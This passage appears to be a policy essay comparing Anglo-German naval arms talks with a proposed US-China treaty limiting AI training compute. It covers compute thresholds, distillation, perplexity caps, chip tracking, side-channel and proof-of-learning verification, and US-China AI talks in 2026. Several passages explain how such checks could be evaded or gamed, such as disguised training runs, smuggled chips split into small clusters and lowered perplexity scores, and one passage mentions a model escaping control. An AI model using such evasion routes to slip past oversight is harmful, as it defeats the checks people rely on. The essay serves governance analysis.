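| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

New Carlisle has the most power but ranks only third in computing. On these figures, Abilene gets more than twice as much computing per megawatt as Horinger and more than four times as much as Wuhu. An equal limit on power would therefore favour the United States until China had more efficient chips, so Beijing would have good reason to reject it.

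A site's power supply can be a poor guide to its computing power. On 6 November, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the Wuhu site's computing power from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents but barely changed its estimate of the power supply. The group now thought the site contained fewer of Huawei's better chips and more of other kinds, including Nvidia's much weaker H20.

Watching power gives early warning. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), builders began clearing the site in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Analysts judged that it was in use partly because satellite images showed the cooling fans turning. The land clearing gave outsiders about twenty months' notice, not much less than Britain had when a German yard laid a keel. They had no comparable warning of what Huawei or its customers would do with the chips.

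### Why a fixed number loses its meaning

Churchill's ratio counted every dreadnought as one ship, although later ones were much more powerful than the first. Three British ships show how quickly the design changed.

| Ship | Begun | Displacement, tons (approximate) | Heavy guns | Weight of one shell, pounds |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Dreadnought | 1905 | 18,000 | Ten 12-inch | 850 |
| Orion | 1909 | 22,000 | Ten 13.5-inch | 1,250 |
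| Queen Elizabeth | 1912 | 27,500 | Eight 15-inch | 1,920 |

The Queen Elizabeth had two fewer heavy guns than the Dreadnought, but if each ship fired all its heavy guns once, the Queen Elizabeth would throw about 80 percent more weight of shell, an increase of about 9 percent a year. This growth came from measurable features of the ship, so the Washington treaty of 1922 could slow it by capping tonnage and gun size.

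AI algorithms have improved much faster, and inspecting the chips would not reveal the improvement. The draft treaty cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that pace, in a little over five years a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match one trained today with the example's 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that a single invention, the transformer network design, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

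Governments could lower the limit every year as training methods improve, but they would soon be regulating ordinary computers. If the cluster limit of 16 H100-equivalents fell by two-thirds each year, it would be below a single chip within three years. The drafters therefore also want to ban research on better training methods, which would be far more intrusive than anything in the naval treaties. They would also let the head of a technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but a change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

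A limit that covered only the first stage of training would miss gains from reinforcement learning, in which a developer gives an existing model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts it to make successful ones more likely. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI abilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, about when laboratories turned to this method. The draft counts reinforcement learning as training, but inspectors would still have to decide whether to include the computation a model uses to make its attempts, which on a chip can look much like the computation used to answer customers.

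Models can also do better with more computing after training. A developer can let a model reason at length before it answers, or run many copies on one problem. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A limit on training would not count the computing used to run models, so a country with more chips could gain an advantage even if both countries trained identical models.

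Distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else has used. The new model's FLOP total does not include the compute used to train the stronger model. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

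How much the Chinese companies gained from distillation is unclear. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), quoted an unnamed American official as saying that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one cause among several, and Chinese officials had defended it in July as a standard technique. Either way, distillation would matter under a treaty, because developers could use models trained beforehand with far more than 10^24 FLOP to train new ones within the limit, unless the rules also covered training data. The draft would let inspectors examine the data for any run above 10^22 FLOP.

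### Limiting capability instead

Since the same amount of compute produces more ability every year, a limit on ability might last longer than a limit on compute. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using Pachocki's measure, perplexity.

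Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a passage one piece at a time and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each piece that actually came next. For *n* pieces,

perplexity = exp[−(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)]

A model that gave the right piece a probability of one in eight every time would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Lower scores are better, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity for models.

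The measure gives a single number that a developer can follow throughout a training run instead of waiting for a finished model. But two laboratories could compare results only if they used the same text and allowed for differences in how their models divide it into pieces. Outsiders would also need access to the model's probabilities, which its written answers do not show.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

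That last objection is particularly serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or completing long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A laboratory that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its model in the ways that most worry advocates of limits. A developer could also easily game the limit by making a model worse at predicting the test passages while leaving its other skills intact.

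A broader set of tests would catch more, but METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Tests also come too late to prevent a dangerous model from existing. The draft treaty uses compute to decide which training runs need permission, and tests of the permitted models to decide whether the thresholds should change. This seems more workable than relying on either alone, though the two governments could then argue about test results as well as FLOP counts.

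### Can governments cap a general-purpose technology?

A more basic objection is that AI is the wrong kind of thing to cap. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call applying the count-and-cap methods of arms control to AI a "category error". They argue that the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, with no change an inspector could see. Countries compete over computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg consider none of these suited to inspections or ceilings.

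Counting chips cannot separate peaceful uses of AI from hostile ones, so a treaty that allowed AI for business and banned it for war would need some other kind of evidence. But a limit on training compute applies equally to a model for lawyers and a model for hackers, because it addresses the danger that a sufficiently capable model might escape control whatever its makers intended.

Dodge and Hochberg also recommend strict export controls on cloud computing, software, talent and chips, including chips already in circulation. Such controls require the American government to locate many of the inputs a training limit would count. If it can restrict these inputs on its own, it should be able to count at least some of them with China's help.

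They could fairly answer that export controls are useful even when they leak, because they only have to slow a rival down, whereas a treaty would also bind the United States. But the leaks are large. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. At Epoch's assumed price of about $25,000 for an H100, that would buy about 120,000 chips, more than the example frontier training run required. Satellites could find a data centre that held them all, but a smuggler who divided them into groups of 300 could break the 10^24 limit many times over with much less risk of discovery.

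Because AI has many uses, a limit on training could also delay useful medical or scientific models, whereas a country lost no civilian benefits by building fewer battleships. The draft allows exemptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that its technical body considers safe, subject to an American or Chinese veto. Each exemption would preserve some of the civilian benefits but give the two governments something new to dispute.

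## How a rival's AI training could be checked

A government that agreed to limit AI training would need to know where its rival's chips were and what they were being used for. In 1909 the Admiralty mainly wanted to know how many German ships were on the slipways and how soon they would be ready.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. These would confirm that the rival trained its declared models as it claims, that those models comply with the rules, that its declared data centres are not running other large computing jobs, and that it has no large undeclared data centres. A scheme is about as strong as the weakest of these checks, because a government that wanted to cheat would do so where it was least likely to be caught.

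Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for checking a rival's AI training, including the one by Baker and colleagues and a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues at Oxford. Both rely on inspectors, cameras, chip registers, satellites and whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals, taken together, give much more attention to watching known chips than to finding hidden ones.

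| Method | Input | Result | What it can establish | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Factory, sales and transfer records | A register of chips and owners | Whether new chips reach declared sites | Outside estimates exist, but no shared register |
| Satellites, cooling and power | Images and electricity records | A list of likely data centres | Where large sites are | In use, reliable above about 10 megawatts |
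| On-site inspection | Access to buildings and equipment | Chip counts, seals, camera records | Whether a site matches its declaration | Routine for nuclear plants, untried for AI treaties |
| External sensors | Electric current or network traffic | An alarm when activity looks undeclared | Whether chips may be training | Laboratory tests |
| Chips that report their use | The chip's own log | A signed certificate | Which code and data produced a model | Some parts on sale, the rest in development |
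| Repeating a sample | Saved stages of training, code and data | A match or mismatch | Whether declared training took place | Research systems, none built for a treaty |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know | Reports and leads | Possible violations of any kind | Used in other fields, could start soon |

### Tracking chips from the factory

Tracking AI chips works best at the factory, because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft treaty, would have inspectors follow each new chip from fabrication to its installation in a declared data centre. Any factory they could not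 monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Each government would also have 120 days to register every cluster above the treaty's size limit, giving the location, type and number of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. Baker and colleagues would require checks on only random samples of chips, and might exempt people who own only a few.

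The harder problem is the chips that companies have already sold. Using data from Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Researchers can trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Many of the rest probably belong to smaller known companies, which leaves perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. About 100,000 modern chips can train a frontier model, so the gap would matter a great deal if one government controlled even a tenth of the unaccounted-for chips, though there is no sign that one does.

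### Finding large sites from outside

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and could fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. It needs far more cooling than other buildings of that size. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings with up to about 18,500 square metres of floor have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building stands out in a satellite image. Joshua Clymer wrote a computer program to recognise data centres from above. It detected every site over 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

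A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. Electricity records are also of limited help. Data centres draw a steady load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and a foreign government would need the local utility's cooperation to see the records.

Since visibility depends on power, it also depends on how efficient the chips are. At the rates Epoch AI estimates for individual sites, 10 megawatts supports about 12,000 H100-equivalents at Stargate Abilene but only about 2,700 at Huawei's site in Wuhu. American analysts could therefore detect smaller amounts of computing in China than Chinese analysts could in the United States, at least until Chinese chips improve.

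Satellites would be more useful for enforcing a high training limit than a low one. The smallest cluster they reliably find has about 10,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster of that size would reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, but would need nearly eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the ceiling in two of the other proposals.

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice if a government hid them. But their estimate of what satellites can find is based on one piece of public research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

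### Inspectors on site

Inspectors could compare the chips in a building with the register, install cameras, and put seals on equipment to show whether anyone had opened it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear sites, already has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would have continuing access to declared data centres. If they could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

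The draft also allows up to twenty challenge inspections of suspected sites a year in each country. The host government would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. That is too short a time to empty a large data centre unnoticed. But inspectors who found the chips would still have to work out what the chips had been computing the day before.

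The procedure for approving these visits is a bigger weakness. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other government would probably treat a veto as evidence of guilt, as Baker and colleagues note happens with refusals in nuclear non-proliferation, but it still could not inspect the building.

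### Telling a training run from ordinary use

Training a model and answering customers' questions use the same chips and the same basic arithmetic, so researchers have tried to tell them apart by measuring the electricity a chip uses.

For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the patterns of permitted activity (answering queries and sitting idle) and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training Kimpson had tried to disguise. When run continuously, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted activity, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

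Those are excellent results for one chip. The false-alarm rate is very rough because it is based on a single alarm, but at that rate 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before acting. Kimpson's model was also tiny, with 168 million adjustable numbers. An alarm did not show that a chip was training, since harmless undeclared work also kept the monitor in alarm almost all the time. The method needs complete, trustworthy recordings of the permitted work, which would be harder to get from a company running many services than from one laboratory chip.

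Other researchers have trained programs on labelled examples of both kinds of work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp identified training with 97 percent accuracy, even for types of model their program had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 percent the same year using measurements from the chips' own monitoring software, according to Kimpson. Accuracy fell sharply against some forms of disguise, to 43 percent in the worst case Kimpson reports.

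Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, whereas a small group can answer customers' queries with little contact with other groups. The draft treaty would therefore let inspectors limit the speed of the links between groups, so that the chips could serve existing models but not train a large new one together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that an advantage of this approach is that inspectors need not examine everything the chips do. But the distinction is based on 2025 training methods, and developers are getting better at training across many scattered sites.

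Compute accounting tries to explain what all the chips at a site were doing. The operator declares its work, inspectors estimate the site's total capacity, and any large difference needs an explanation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes secure hardware that would issue a receipt for each job without revealing its contents. If the receipts added up to the full capacity of a developer's data centres and none belonged to a forbidden run, the developer would have shown that no such run took place there.

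Accounts of a site's computing will never be exact. At a site with a million H100-equivalents, an unexplained 5 percent equals the computing power of 50,000 H100s. Baker and colleagues therefore think external sensors are most suitable when a modest amount of undeclared computing would not be dangerous. Reducing the error might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

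*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would need to be installed in far fewer places. It would sit on the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world and record everything that passed through. The device is still a design, and inspectors would have to infer what happened inside a cluster from what entered and left it.

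### Chips that report their own use

A chip can record its own work in much more detail than an outside sensor can. Secure boot, a feature of some existing processors, is meant to let a chip start only with approved software. That software could record which code and data the chip used and sign the record with a secret key stored in the hardware. Inspectors would receive a certificate that a particular model came from a particular training run. Programmers have already published a limited open-source version.

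Nvidia, Huawei and Google have released or announced chips with a related feature, Confidential Computing, which lets a program work on encrypted data without showing the data to the people running the program. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

These features would have to withstand more under a treaty than in commercial use, because the chip's owner might be a government determined to defeat them. The features have a poor record so far. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology. Owners cannot easily repair a flaw in the hardware itself. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has about five times that many frontier chips.

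The drafters of the 2025 treaty expected reliable on-chip mechanisms to take two to five years to develop, and then more time to build into new chips. They thought owners could retrofit old chips in one to two years if inspectors were already tracking them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still places on-chip FLOP counters and remote off-switches at the research stage. Most of the mechanisms it considers highly feasible are for monitoring or administrative enforcement, and are not the ones a treaty would need most.

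### Repeating a sample of the training

If inspectors can repeat part of a developer's training on their own chips, they do not have to rely on the developer's chips. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that governments use this approach to verify limits on large training runs. The proposal drew on proof-of-learning, a method other researchers had published in 2021. Later versions are more detailed, but most follow the same steps.

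1. The developer divides the run into short segments and saves the state of the model at the start and end of each, along with a record of the data it used.
2. It gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of these files, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them.
3. The inspectors choose segments at random, after the developer has handed over the fingerprint.
4. They load the starting state, repeat the training and compare the result with the developer's.

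The results need only match approximately, because the same training can come out slightly differently on different chips. If a share *f* of the segments is false and the inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of picking at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 5 percent of the segments are false, checking 60 at random gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If 1 percent are false, they need to check about 300 for the same chance. In a run of 10,000 segments, that would mean repeating 3 percent of the training. For a run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, the checks would keep 10,000 H100s busy for almost a month, which is a lot of computing, though much less than the original training required.

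Three systems from 2026 use this idea for other purposes. *SciCheck* (2026) helps scientists verify one another's experiments. It chooses its segments with a random number generated only after the developer has committed to its files. *OVIG* (2026) lets a model's owner check work done by a hired computing provider. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) is for a customer who pays a company to adapt a secret model. It repeats small pieces of the work inside protected hardware, so the customer can check the computation without receiving the model.

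A match shows that the declared training probably took place, but not that the developer did no other training, so inspectors would still need sensors or some form of accounting. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer might be able to fabricate results that pass a simple comparison, and they list better tests among the unsolved research problems.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

A large secret project needs many people, some of whom may reveal it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to an early version of Gemini, not counting many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Inspectors could question staff about a narrow list of agreed topics and look for contradictions. A whistleblower programme would let people report violations through anonymous channels and regular private meetings with inspectors.

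The draft treaty would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers, void any contract terms that limit the right to report violations, and require governments to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection. Baker and colleagues also suggest financial rewards. The drafters left these out, partly because they might look like paying citizens to betray their country.

These programmes are relatively cheap, need no new technology and could begin before the sensors are ready. They would also make the other checks harder to defeat, because tampering with chips or hiding a building also requires people. But their success rate is impossible to predict, because it would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal or frightened they were. A government could keep a project to a small, carefully watched group. There will also be fewer people to ask as AI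 takes over more of the work of building AI.

Under the treaty, national intelligence agencies would still look for the same evidence without the other country's permission. The treaty's technical body would pass everything it learned to both the United States and China, and each would make its own assessment.

### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

Someone who copied a model's weights, the numbers set during training, would have the finished product, whereas a British officer who toured a German shipyard might only have learned how to build a better battleship. Developers would also worry about losing their training methods and data, and governments about revealing which data centres served their armed forces and how much computing they could gather in an emergency. Coe and Vaynman identified the same dangers in other weapons inspections, but with AI, more of the secrets are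 in the place that inspectors most need to examine.

The designs are meant to let inspectors run a test without seeing the material they are testing. Baker and colleagues propose trusted clusters, small groups of chips that both governments help to secure. The inspecting government supplies and operates the chips, so it knows that nobody has rigged the test. The inspected government supervises their use and controls everything that leaves the building. The cluster can receive a model's weights but release only a short answer, such as pass or fail. External sensors would need similar precautions, with a simple design that both governments had examined and limits on what each device could transmit.

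Until such systems exist, the draft treaty relies mainly on supervised access. Inspectors could examine a developer's code and data but could not take data or electronic storage away. At military and intelligence sites, the draft allows more automated checks and gives foreign inspectors less access. The drafters admit that this unequal treatment might seem unfair. Weaker checks at these sites are also awkward because a secret military project is one of the violations each side would fear most.

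Even pass-or-fail answers can reveal something when inspectors collect thousands of them. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article, that regular reports of chip use might show how often a laboratory ran experiments or how reliable a country's computing was. An analyst could combine these reports with satellite images and hiring records, and better AI would extract more from the same data years later. A government that feared this would release less information. Its rival would then be less certain of compliance and demand more access, which would increase the first government's fear.

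Daley proposes designing each check to separate evidence of compliance from all other information, and to let the inspected government confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of that other information in six limited tasks. Nobody has shown that the approach would work for a whole treaty against a hostile government.

### Which checks would have helped in 1909

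Several of these methods would have been useful to the Admiralty. A register with advance notice would have obliged Germany to declare its two early contracts in 1908. Resident inspectors could have reported progress in the yards. Records of armour deliveries, the equivalent of tracking chips from the factory, would have helped show that German ships took longer to build than the Admiralty assumed. Interviews with the shipbuilders might have confirmed that they started early to keep their men employed.

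Britain could not have learned from any of this what Germany might do later with its spare capacity. This uncertainty is more serious for AI, because a data centre that had passed every inspection could begin a forbidden run as soon as its owner expelled the inspectors, and a large data centre would exceed the draft treaty's ceiling within hours. The treaty would limit this danger by capping chip production. Once the technology exists, the treaty would also let the executive council disable chips remotely if inspectors could not verify their use.

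Other doubts about AI had no counterpart when the Admiralty was tracking German battleships. A rival could secretly use declared chips for undeclared work. It could also copy a finished model overnight and send it to another site. Better algorithms can make chips that inspectors have already counted several times more powerful.

### Monitoring for warning, without a cap

Daley argues that the United States and China might accept some monitoring even if they could not agree on a limit. Each government would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Runs could be as large as the government liked, but failing to declare one above that size would break the agreement. A joint technical office would compare records from laboratories and cloud companies with the inventory of chips, and ask for access if the two did not match.

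In 1909 Grey similarly proposed that the two admiralties exchange information even if Germany would not limit its fleet. Under either proposal, neither government has to prepare for the worst it can imagine. Each side would give up less under Daley's version than under a cap, since neither has to stop training. But it would not prevent either country from training a dangerous model, so it would not satisfy people who want a limit because they fear losing control of AI.

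Such an agreement also depends on what the leading country expects. If its leaders believe that a small lead could become permanent and decisive, advance warning helps only their rival, so they have no reason to provide it. Daley thinks an agreement is plausible only while neither government can be sure that a lead will last.

Daley points out that discovering a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model comes too late. By that standard, a register updated every 90 days would be too slow, but a sensor that raised an alarm within seconds would be fast enough if it worked in a full-sized data centre.

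Even with better technology, governments would still have to decide how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and no scientist had calculated that three visits were too few or seven enough. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which would have required inspectors.

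Scientists from several countries later spent two decades testing methods that became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI is changing too quickly for that and calls for short rounds of joint tests to measure what each verification system detects, what information it leaks and how soon it gives warning. Government agencies, laboratories and chip makers could start with separate national trials or unofficial exercises before either government commits to a treaty.

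## What Washington and Beijing have offered each other on AI

The United States and China have not negotiated any limit on AI training. By early December 2026 they had opened a dialogue on AI, promised to create a channel for warning each other of serious incidents and, according to the United States, agreed that humans should take part in military decisions. None of these commitments restricts the size of the models their companies can train.

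### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that the Americans wanted to discuss AI's most extreme risks, while the Chinese wanted Washington to lift its export controls on chips. The meeting achieved little, although later that year the two governments agreed on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. They then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years, according to the newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

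Trump and Xi agreed to resume AI talks when Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced the decision on 19 May, in a statement carried in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but gave no agenda. The White House had not yet formally announced the plan, though Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had informally confirmed it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" and might start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin.

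The first session took place in September as part of the regular trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier for economic policy, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington later that week.

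Each government then published its own version of the agreement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and promised another exchange "by November". The Chinese text called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and scheduled the exchange for some time in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and neither quoted passage defines an incident. As of 17 November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what the country receiving an alert should do, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Britain and Germany were at a similar point in April 1911, when they had agreed in principle to exchange naval information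 but had not settled how.

A channel is also useful only if the other side answers. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the next stage to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The Chinese summary of the September agreement did not mention either subject. A week after the speech, the governments had still not announced a date for the November round.

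Neither government appears to have announced since then that a separate round took place or produced any result. As late as 23 November, Brookings held a public discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the two countries were taking the dialogue forward. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue, so officials may count that meeting as part of it, although a conversation between presidents is not the technical exchange he had described.

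The main AI outcome from Shenzhen was the statement on military decisions, which Bessent announced in a television interview the next day. According to AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Like the British promise of 1912 to make no unprovoked attack, the statement requires little of either government. It would also be very hard to verify, because an outsider could not easily tell whether an officer had made a decision or only approved a machine's recommendation.

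### What each government wants

The two governments want different things from the talks, and both have larger demands on other subjects.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Wants from the AI talks | Warning of serious incidents, shared testing methods, powerful models kept from non-state groups | Exchanges between equals, cooperation against misuse, a central role for the United Nations |
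| Wants on other subjects | Chinese influence on Iran, larger supplies of rare earths | Looser controls on chips, an end to American arms sales to Taiwan |
| Is unwilling to give up | Its lead in AI | Its chance to catch up |

Trump has publicly rejected limits on AI. In September he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump objected to global rules, which leaves some room for bilateral ones, but he has given no sign of wanting those either.

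Chinese officials sound more favourable to cooperation but have not proposed a limit on training. Before the Beijing summit Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, called for a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should check their brakes before setting off. Xi told Trump in September that they could guard together against the misuse of AI. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but regarded the UN as the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Lim and Kok report that Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. China might well object to a low ceiling on training for the same reason, since it would freeze the American lead in chips and existing models.

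Chinese scholars, who do not speak for their government, have been more specific about the terms they would accept. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wants the two countries to exchange incident reports and testing methods. But she says China would not accept "being folded passively" into reviews that the United States designed alone, or a closed club of technological powers that left out poorer countries. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy institute in Beijing, argue that only China and the United States can bring the world to an effective system of governance. The two views are compatible if the two powers first reach an agreement between themselves and later open it to others, as the 2025 treaty proposes.

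### Chips in place of neutrality

The outside demand most closely tied to AI concerns American export controls, which restrict the chips that China can buy. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, which he described as second-tier, was still the most advanced chip available to Chinese buyers with a licence. China brought up the controls in Geneva, and some Americans have since discussed a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease the controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. Carnegie argues that the United States should reject such a deal now, as it did in 2024.

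The demand partly resembles the one for neutrality in 1912. The country that is behind wants something that the leading country considers part of its security. The leader could also lose more if the bargain failed, because it could stop selling chips but could hardly recover those it had already delivered. About 100,000 H200s would be enough to train a frontier model.

Export controls are much easier to divide into instalments than a promise of neutrality. Washington could license a fixed number of chips each quarter and stop if China broke the agreement. It could also license them only for data centres that inspectors had registered, which would help with verification, since smuggled chips are among the hardest to find.

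Chips have a different drawback as a concession, because China could use them for the AI training that the agreement is meant to limit. It is as if Britain had offered Germany gun mountings in return for a promise to build fewer battleships. A "chips for safety" deal would therefore make most sense if inspections were in place first, and least sense if China gave only general promises about safety in return.

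It is also unclear how much China would now give up for them. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Chinese buyers may also be holding out for better chips or avoiding dependence on a supplier that could cut them off. Chinese commentators argue that tighter controls will only push their companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). If they are right, Washington will be able to get less each year in return for lifting the controls.

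Both sides also seem to believe that time favours them, and a similar belief made Britain and Germany less willing to compromise in 1912. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the September talks because it feared China was pulling ahead. Wilhelm II had read Britain's approach the same way.

Taiwan may be a closer parallel to the neutrality question than chips are. Xi wants the United States to stop selling arms to Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, reports that a White House review was holding up a package worth more than $14 billion in September, and that Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip". American officials have since stressed that policy on Taiwan is unchanged. Like a promise of neutrality, a promise to stop arming Taiwan would affect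 the course of a possible war and alarm others who count on American support. It would also be hard to make in stages, because the first announcement would do much of the damage.

Neither government has publicly made an AI agreement depend on Taiwan. WPLG's *Trump hails ‘truly great friendship’ with China’s Xi Jinping as summit begins* (2026) reports that AI and Taiwan were both on the agenda in September, along with Iran and tariffs. Since the AI talks began inside the trade consultations, officials could easily start exchanging concessions on one subject for concessions on another.

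So far, disputes over chips have not stopped small agreements. The US Commerce Department tightened its controls on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but according to Bessent the presidents still agreed on military AI. Similarly, the Anglo-German talks on Africa continued after the naval talks failed. A limit on training would require far more of both governments than an incident channel, and Beijing would have much more reason to insist on chips in return.

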